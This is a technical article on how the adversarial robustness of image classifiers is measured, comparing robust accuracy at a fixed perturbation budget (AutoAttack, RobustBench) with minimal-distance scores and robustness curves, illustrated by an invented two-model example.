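# Measuring adversarial robustness: accuracy under a fixed perturbation budget and its alternatives

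## Adversarial examples and the distance to the nearest error

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the most familiar cases, a person sees the same object in a photograph before and after the change, but the model gives the altered version an unrelated label. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such changes. Researchers usually measure it as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change up to a fixed size. They have also proposed several other measures, and two measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

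Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that for every deep neural network they studied and every sample they tried, they could construct a near-identical image that the network got wrong. They had expected a network that recognises objects well to be stable under imperceptible changes, since such changes cannot alter what an image shows. Adversarial examples are an obvious security concern, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a reason to look for them even where nobody is attacking. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the fault, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case can find it.

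### Classifiers and their boundaries

A classifier takes an input $x$, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and returns one of $C$ labels. A neural network does this by computing one score per class. These scores, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, are the logits, and the predicted label is the class with the highest one. Networks usually pass the logits through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities:

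$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{c} e^{f_c(x)}}$$

Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes the prediction.

An input can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each number in the input. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel (red, green, blue), so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with one label. Regions with different labels meet at the decision boundary, where the top two logits tie. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes finding an adversarial example as finding a point close to $x$ on the wrong side of this boundary.

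The standard example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on the scale GoogLeNet uses internally. The picture looked the same, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

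Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why small changes to an input can have a large effect. The model's score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$, so a change $\delta$ shifts it by $w^\top \delta$. If no input value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the most damaging perturbation changes each one by exactly $\varepsilon$, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With $n$ input values and weights of average size $m$, this shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though no single value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and with weights of similar size they typically shift the score by only about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For 3,072 input values, the most damaging shift is about 55 times larger than the typical random one. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that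 they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

In the original experiments, Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial changes with random noise. They added noise to handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard data set, until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with less than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced its accuracy to zero.

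### The size of a change

"Slightly" needs a unit, and the field mostly uses the family of $\ell_p$ norms. For a change $\delta$ with entries $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, the general formula is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Four members of the family matter in practice. The last column below gives the size of one small change that raises the first of three values by 3, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third by 4.

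| Norm | What it measures | Formula | Size of (3, 0, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | how many values change | number of $i$ with $\delta_i \neq 0$ | 2 |
| $\ell_1$ | total change | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 7 |
| $\ell_2$ | straight-line distance | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | 5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | largest change to any one value | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 4 |

The $\ell_0$ count is not strictly a norm, and the general formula gives $\ell_\infty$ only as a limit, but the names are standard. An $\ell_0$ bound lets an attacker change a few pixels completely, while an $\ell_\infty$ bound lets them change every pixel slightly. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ but acknowledged that no such distance perfectly measures what people see as similar.

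The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. Budgets for images are often fractions of 255, such as 8/255, because an 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every red, green and blue value by up to 8 levels in either direction, about 3% of the full range.

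Budgets in different norms do not convert into one another. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses budgets of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. Neither budget's set of allowed changes contains the other's. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74, far over the $\ell_2$ budget, while changing a single value by half the full range stays within that budget but exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ one.

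### Threat models and minimal distance

A norm and a budget are part of a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what they know of the model. Carlini and colleagues also include the attacker's goal, which may be to cause one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted attack). For a malware detector, the only error that counts may be classifying a malicious program as harmless. They insist on a stated threat model because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attack that uses some other kind of change may be interesting, but it does not refute a claim that a defence withstands $\ell_2$ changes up to 1.5.

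Evaluations usually assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. This is the strongest assumption about the attacker's knowledge. It follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Carlini and Wagner call the assumption both conservative and realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute on its answers, attack the substitute, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

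Once the norm is settled, each input has a minimal distance, the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it:

$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and $x+\delta$ must still be a valid image. If the model already misclassifies $x$, no change is needed and $d(x) = 0$. Some definitions, including the one in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), use the model's original prediction instead of the correct label, so a misclassified input can have a positive distance.

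For a two-class linear classifier that predicts the sign of $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the distance to the nearest error has an exact formula. In $\ell_2$, the shortest path to an error is perpendicular to the decision boundary and has length $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$. In $\ell_\infty$, the distance is $|f(x)| / \|w\|_1$. With weights $(3, 4)$ and a score of 1, the distance is 1/5 in $\ell_2$ and 1/7 in $\ell_\infty$.

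Deep networks have no such formula, and the exact distance can be computed only for small ones. *DeepFool* treats the network as linear near the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. The size of the change found by any successful attack is only an upper limit on $d(x)$, and it can be much larger than the true distance. For CaffeNet, a network trained on the image collection ImageNet, a cruder one-step method put the average distance at 3.5% of the image's size, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool to find changes averaging 0.27%.

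### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks use the same tool that trains the network, the gradient of a loss. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is high when the model gives the correct label $y$ for an input $x$ a low probability. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters to choose the direction of each adjustment. An attacker instead takes the gradient with respect to the input and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

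The panda attack did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced a version with many small steps, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated version, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard tool:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

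The attack starts at a random point within the budget and moves each value by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then returns the result to the nearest point in the allowed set $x+S$, and the attack repeats both steps. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, projecting means clipping each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. For example, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a colour value of 120 might start at 117. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would reach 129, so the projection returns it to 128.

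PGD looks for the highest loss within a given budget, whereas *DeepFool* looks for the smallest change that alters the classification. PGD can also miss its target, because the loss has many separate peaks. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly equal loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. PGD is still in everyday use. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, uses a 20-step version with random starts and several restarts.

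### Adversarial training

The same attack can serve as a defence. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked versions of its own training inputs, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The attacker looks for the allowed change that increases the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses parameters that keep the loss low despite that change (the outer minimum). In practice, these two steps alternate. For each batch of images, the procedure runs PGD against the current network and then updates the parameters on the altered images as if they were ordinary data.

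Adversarial training can fail if the attack used to generate training examples is weak. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with the one-step method and cut its error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger perturbation budgets, networks trained this way learned to handle one-step examples but had no resistance to PGD.

They trained their own CIFAR-10 network against seven PGD steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$ (on the 0–255 scale). It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images. The method has since improved, and by March 2021 the best model on RobustBench reached 66.56% accuracy at the same budget, under harder tests built around AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On unaltered images, according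 to *VanillaBench* (2026), the most robust models available still score between 4.6 and 15.1 percentage points below the median conventionally trained model.

### Two models and ten inputs

An invented example with two models, A and B, and the same ten test inputs makes the measures easier to compare. The table gives each input's minimal distance for each model in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, in units of 1/255. These distances are exact, not estimated by an attack.

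| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Model B | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |

Both models misclassify input 1 without any perturbation. Model A misclassifies input 3 once the budget reaches 3/255 (a budget equal to the distance is enough), while model B classifies it correctly until the budget reaches 6/255. Input 6 is the only one whose distance to the nearest error is larger for A than for B. For A, half of the inputs have a distance of exactly 9/255, which could happen when training pushes the boundary just past a chosen budget of 8/255 and no further.

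Even with exact distances, there is more than one way to judge robustness from such a table, and published work does not agree on which to use. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticizes the inconsistency between papers that report how often an attack succeeds at a fixed budget and those that report the median size of the change it needs.

Part of the disagreement is over whether to test if a harmful change exists within the budget or to measure how near it is. With a budget of 8/255, input 10 is safe on both models, so a yes-or-no test treats them alike, even though the distances to the nearest error are 9 and 20. For this reason, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) used two statistics in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. Frequency is how often inputs have an error within the budget. Severity is the average distance to the error among those inputs, so a smaller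 number is worse. A model can fail on few inputs but under very small changes, or on many inputs but only under changes close to the budget. They thought frequency was usually more important and used severity to separate models that fail about equally often.

The distance to the nearest error does not measure how many harmful changes there are. Two models may both have their nearest error at 3/255, even though one has a small region of errors that only a careful search would find and the other has errors in most directions.

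The usual threat model gives every input the same perturbation budget, and the attacker cannot use what is left over from one input on another. If the limit applied to the average change instead, an attacker could leave input 10 alone and use its share of the budget on inputs closer to the boundary.

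## The case for one fixed budget: robust accuracy

Robust accuracy sets a pass mark for distances. For a chosen norm and budget $\varepsilon$, an input passes if its minimal distance is larger than $\varepsilon$, and the score is the share of test inputs that pass:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,d(x_i) > \varepsilon\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of test inputs, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) write the score in this form in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Croce and colleagues define it equivalently as the fraction of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. With a budget of zero, the score is ordinary accuracy, which is 90% for both models in the ten-input example.

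At $\varepsilon = 8$ (in units of 1/255), model A passes on inputs 6 to 10, which all have a distance of 9, so its robust accuracy is 50%. Model B fails on inputs 4, 5 and 6, where its distance of 7 is just under the budget, and passes only on inputs 7 to 10. Its robust accuracy is 40%, so A is more robust by this measure.

Nobody has the exact distances for a real network. Computing exact robust accuracy for $\ell_p$ budgets is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays practical as networks grow. Researchers instead attack every test input and count the ones the network still classifies correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger, undiscovered attack might make the network misclassify some of those inputs.

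### Why one harmful change is enough

The main argument for robust accuracy is that an attacker chooses the input. If a classifier labels an image correctly under 99.9% of the allowed changes, an attacker who can find one of the others can still cause an error. An average over changes would hide this, so robust accuracy counts an input as a failure if any allowed change causes an error.

Mądry and colleagues based their 2017 work on this reasoning. Earlier defences mostly targeted particular attacks, and it was hard to know what they guaranteed against others. Mądry and colleagues first stated the guarantee they wanted, that no change in the allowed set fools the model, and then derived a training method from it. They also proposed their min-max objective as a quantitative measure of robustness.

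The training objective and the test score are closely related. If the loss $L$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the attacker's maximum is 1 for every input that some allowed change can cause the model to misclassify, and the average of these maxima is one minus the robust accuracy. Training needs a smoother loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. When this loss is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, the correct label has a probability above one half and must be the prediction. A model is therefore robust on an input if its worst-case loss there stays below that value. However, training uses only the worst case that PGD finds, so it can underestimate the true worst-case loss.

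Defenders of the score also want results from different papers to be comparable. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and wrote that it was often unclear which defences worked and which only made the usual attacks fail. An earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, tested many combinations of attacks and defences, but Nicholas Carlini criticised it for averaging over attacks, using threat models the defences were not trained for, and allowing excessively large perturbations. Averaging is the plainest mistake, because a defence that always stops nine attacks but never stops a tenth would average 90%, while its robust accuracy could be zero.

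### AutoAttack

A shared budget does little to make results comparable if some papers attack their own models more skillfully than others. To remove this variation, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every model.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which addresses a weakness of ordinary PGD by adjusting the step size instead of keeping it fixed. Auto-PGD begins with a step of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step was not halved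 at that check. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far, so it gradually shifts from exploring widely to refining what it has found.

The two versions differ in the loss they maximise. One uses cross-entropy, which has a flaw: when $p_y$ is very close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no prediction but pushes $p_y$ towards 1, so a model can seem robust merely because its logits are large. This is one form of gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail although harmful changes exist. The other version uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

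$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)}$$

Here $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2, the loss is $-4/8 = -0.5$. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it. The loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that steers the image towards one wrong class at a time, trying the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

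Like DeepFool, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget. It also tries nine target classes in turn, treating the boundary between the correct class and each target as flat. The fourth attack, Square, uses no gradients, so zero gradients do not stop it. It makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, using only the model's output scores and at most 5,000 queries per image.

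Croce and Hein combined four attacks because any one of them can fail badly. The table gives their results for three CIFAR-10 networks (from Wang and Zhang, Atzmon and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues) under $\ell_\infty$ budgets of about 8/255. Each figure is the percentage of test images the network still classified correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
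|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

FAB was the strongest single attack on the first two networks but found no adversarial examples on the third. The combined score is also lower than any single attack's score, because the attacks succeed on different images and AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds.

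Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. In the one exception, the original figure, obtained with a PGD variant using 180 restarts, was 0.03 points lower. A CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, and several later defences that had claimed the best robustness to date scored well below that.

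Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. It still serves that purpose well. Scionis and colleagues compared it with ensembles they built from newer attacks, using 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models that had played no part in designing the ensembles. At the standard $\ell_\infty$ budgets, AutoAttack's estimates of robust accuracy were still tighter by 0.2 points on average. In $\ell_2$, the largest new ensemble reduced robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did.

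### RobustBench and its current scores

The RobustBench leaderboard made these conventions standard. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves, applying its four attacks in sequence, each only to the images on which the earlier ones failed. If an outside attack gives a lower accuracy, they list that result too. On the site, they describe AutoAttack and attacks tailored to a single defence as complementary, and say the number they care about is the best known robust accuracy, the lowest that any attack has reached.

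The network from Xiao and colleagues shows why Croce and colleagues accept outside attacks. Square alone had done better on it than the gradient-based attacks, a warning sign because an attacker with less information should not do better. When Croce and colleagues reran Square with 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks finish.

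The leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an input. Croce and colleagues report that, in their experience, these features mostly make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. They concede that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and say they would lift them if a reliable standard test for these models appeared.

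RobustBench uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, alongside the CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 and 0.5. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier papers. They reason that perturbations of this size should not change the true label of any ordinary test image.

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* collected the AutoAttack scores of all 186 adversarially trained models in four of RobustBench's rankings, including one for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

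| Data set and budget | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Highest robust accuracy | Same model without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The four models with the highest scores all use *MeanSparse* (2024), which is added to a network after adversarial training. Before each activation function, it inserts a filter that removes small deviations from each feature's typical value over the training set, so an attacker can no longer use them.

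*MeanSparse*'s first place on CIFAR-10 is less certain. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different network as number one in RobustBench, a large WideResNet by Bartoldson and colleagues from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). This is probably because *VanillaBench* sorts by AutoAttack alone, while the leaderboard also counts lower scores from other attacks. The test protocol also affects scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB and used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images in its own tests, and its scores were about half a point higher than RobustBench's for the same models.

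On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest robust accuracy has risen from about 46% in 2017 to 66.56% in early 2021 and 75.28% now, though the newest model in the collection dates from 2024. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier scaling experiments point to a possible ceiling near 90% at this budget, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people. People do far better than networks on the rest, and Salvatore and colleagues judge that more than ten years of research have not brought networks close to the robustness of human vision.

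### What the score leaves out

Robust accuracy records only whether the model fails on each input within the budget. In the ten-input example, model A fails on input 2 at 2/255 and model B fails on input 6 only at 7/255, but both count equally as failures. Raising B's three distances of 7/255 to just above 8/255 would increase its score from 40% to 70%, while raising its distance on input 10 from 20/255 to 200/255 would not change the score. The score also doesn't depend on how many different changes make the model fail on an input, and AutoAttack stops attacking an image after the first success.

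An average over inputs can also hide which ones fail. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy differed widely between the ten CIFAR-10 classes and dropped especially steeply for deer under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

Reporting a single budget was nonetheless the norm when RobustBench began. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019, ICLR 2020 and ICML 2020. Twelve papers gave results for only one threshold, five for a handful, and five for a wide range. Three of the last five studied randomised smoothing, which produces a guaranteed distance for each input, so reporting a range of thresholds took almost no extra work.

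Risse and colleagues knew of no published reasons for the customary thresholds, and they worried about everyone training and testing at the same one. A training method can move the decision boundary just past the threshold and no further, as may have happened with model A. They saw possible signs of this in two real networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.1, one on MNIST and one on a similar set of clothing images. For both, the share of failures began to climb at a different rate at a budget of about 0.1, which a test at 0.1 alone could not have revealed.

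### The threshold as a convention

Croce and colleagues, who run RobustBench, call robustness to small $\ell_p$ changes "necessary but not sufficient" and warn that a good score does not guarantee that a model is safe in real use. They treat 8/255 as a common reference point, without claiming that danger begins there. Risse and colleagues attribute the persistence of single thresholds to a lack of awareness of their shortcomings, but that does not explain RobustBench's choice. A leaderboard has to rank models, and ranking them by whole curves would require a further rule, since two models may swap places as the budget grows. Testing more budgets also takes more computation. Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack at ten budgets for each model to trace its results across a range.

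This is a good argument for having a shared threshold, but a weaker one for the particular values. The requirement that the true label stay the same rules out budgets that are too large, but it gives no reason to prefer 8/255 to 4/255. The exact value may not matter much for comparing training methods. If two groups both train against changes of 8/255 and test at 8/255, the method with the higher score came closer to their shared goal.

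The comparison is less fair to methods with a different aim. RobustBench also lists a model from Ding and colleagues, who tried to give each input the largest margin possible instead of training for one fixed radius. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 41.44%, below that of the older network from Mądry and colleagues. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that such differences in purpose strongly affect the scores, and note them in the leaderboard's footnotes.

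## The case for distance: smallest perturbations and full robustness curves

Ding and colleagues trained their network for large margins. Checking whether they succeeded requires measuring distances, which a test at 8/255 does not do. Scoring models by distance is older than scoring them at a fixed budget. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described finding an adversarial example as a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, and they compared six MNIST classifiers by the average size of that change. They measured it as the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The most accurate of the six, with 1.54% test error, had an average distance of 0.065. A linear classifier with an extreme penalty on large weights had the largest average distance, 0.14, even though it got 20% of the test digits wrong.

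Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues went further and defined a classifier's robustness as an average of this kind. They divide the smallest change for each input by the input's size, both in $\ell_2$, and average the results. Two of their CIFAR-10 networks again rank differently by accuracy and by distance. A network with 11.5% test error scored 0.023, meaning that a change of 2.3% of the image's size was enough on average to change its prediction, while an older design with 22.6% test error scored 0.030.

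The DeepFool paper also used the average perturbation size to compare training methods. A little extra training on DeepFool's adversarial examples raised this average by about 50% for the MNIST networks and by about 40% for the more accurate CIFAR-10 network. Extra training on one-step adversarial examples sometimes lowered it. The one-step attack gives a cruder estimate of the distances than DeepFool, and using it to measure robustness exaggerated the effect of the extra training and hid an early loss of robustness.

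Carlini and Wagner used the same kind of score to evaluate a well-known defence, defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first one. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image, so the success rate could not distinguish one network from another, and they compared the sizes of the changes their attacks needed. For the easiest wrong label, distillation raised the mean $\ell_2$ distance from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distance was still below the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 that RobustBench later adopted.

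### How attacks look for the smallest change

Unlike PGD, a minimum-norm attack must both cross the decision boundary and stay as close as possible to the original input. The main designs differ in how they combine these two goals.

DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps to the approximation's boundary. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and steps towards the nearest. In one dimension, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. If the score is $x^2 - 4$ and the input is 3, the nearest boundary is at 2, and the steps lead to 2.17, then 2.006, then almost exactly 2. At the end, DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2% so that the input crosses the boundary.

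DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps on real networks. But it never checks whether another part of the boundary was closer, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say it may miss the smallest perturbation. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's slower attack found perturbations with a mean $\ell_2$ size of 0.17, while DeepFool's averaged 0.85.

That slower attack turns the two aims into one sum. For a target class $t$, it minimises

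$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big)$$

The second term is a penalty that disappears once the target class has the highest logit. The constant $c$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term. Suppose the target class trails by 6 and each unit of change closes the gap by 2, so the true distance is 3. With $c = 1$, the sum is lowest at a change of 1, which is short of the boundary. From $c = 3$ upwards, it is lowest at exactly 3. In practice, a very large $c$ gives worse results because the penalty dominates the first gradient steps and the distance has little effect on them. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest $c$ that works. When they compared seven penalties, they tried 20 values of $c$ by binary search and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each. The worst penalty, the cross-entropy loss that earlier work had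 favoured, gave distances up to about three times as large as the best.

The sum needs adjusting for other norms. An $\ell_\infty$ term depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks the change to one pixel while the change to another grows, and then does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner replace the term with a penalty on every pixel change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes are below it. For $\ell_0$, they run the $\ell_2$ attack repeatedly, and after each run they freeze the pixel that contributes least, until the attack fails with the remaining pixels.

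Searching for $c$ separately on every image is expensive. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, dropped the exchange rate and returned to PGD, but with a radius that moves. Their attack, FMN, alternates two steps:

- It sets the radius. Until it has found an error, it uses DeepFool's linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. After a success it shrinks the radius by a small percentage, and after a later failure it enlarges the radius again.
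- It moves the image one gradient step towards a wrong label and projects the result back inside the current radius.

If an input's nearest error is at 5/255 and the attack succeeds at a linear estimate of 6/255, it cuts the radius by 10% to 5.4/255. It succeeds there too, so it cuts another 10% to 4.86/255, where it fails. By then the percentage may have fallen to 5%, and the radius rises to 5.10/255. The adjustments keep shrinking, and the attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found. Pintor and colleagues found that FMN matched the best existing $\ell_2$ attacks and mostly found equal or smaller perturbations in the other three norms, with less computation.

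In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues applied the same idea to Auto-PGD, the strongest component of AutoAttack in many tests. Their version, APGD-min, keeps the original updates and scheduled halving of the step size, but gives each image its own radius. After a success, the radius shrinks towards the smallest successful change found so far; otherwise it expands. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. They then combined APGD-min with FMN and several other minimum-norm attacks, choosing the combination by how close it came to the best results of the whole pool. For each image, they kept the smallest change that any attack in the combination found.

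*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) showed that formal verification can find an adversarial change that is provably the smallest. In practice, though, the distances used usually come from attacks, which give only upper limits on the smallest distance.

### The robustness curve and its area

Once every test input has a distance, robust accuracy at any budget is the fraction of inputs whose distance exceeds that budget. Pintor and colleagues give this as the main reason to prefer minimum-norm attacks for evaluation, since one run covers every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack must be rerun for each. The robustness curve, which Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer proposed in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019), plots robust accuracy against the budget. For $N$ test inputs, the curve starts at ordinary accuracy and drops by $1/N$ each time the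 budget reaches another input's distance.

The area under this curve equals the mean minimal distance. To see why, take the definition of robust accuracy and integrate over all budgets:

$$\int_0^\infty \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \int_0^\infty \mathbf{1}\big[\,d(x_i) > \varepsilon\,\big]\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(x_i)$$

Each input contributes 1 at every budget below its distance and 0 from there on, so the area under the curve is the average distance across inputs. The score that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 therefore summarizes the whole curve, up to the choice of unit.

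For the two invented models, with budgets and distances in units of 1/255, the figures are:

| | Robust accuracy at 0 | At 4 | At 8 | At 10 | Mean distance | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 50% | 0% | 5.9 | 7 |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 40% | 40% | 9.4 | 7 |

Model A leads only for budgets from 7 up to just under 9, a range that includes the customary budget of 8. Below 2 the models tie, and everywhere else B is ahead, often by a wide margin. A's result is also brittle, since raising the attacker's budget from 8 to 9 cuts its accuracy from 50% to zero. The medians tie because a median marks roughly where a curve passes 50%, and A's curve is flat at 50% from 5 to 9, so its median is by convention the midpoint, 7.

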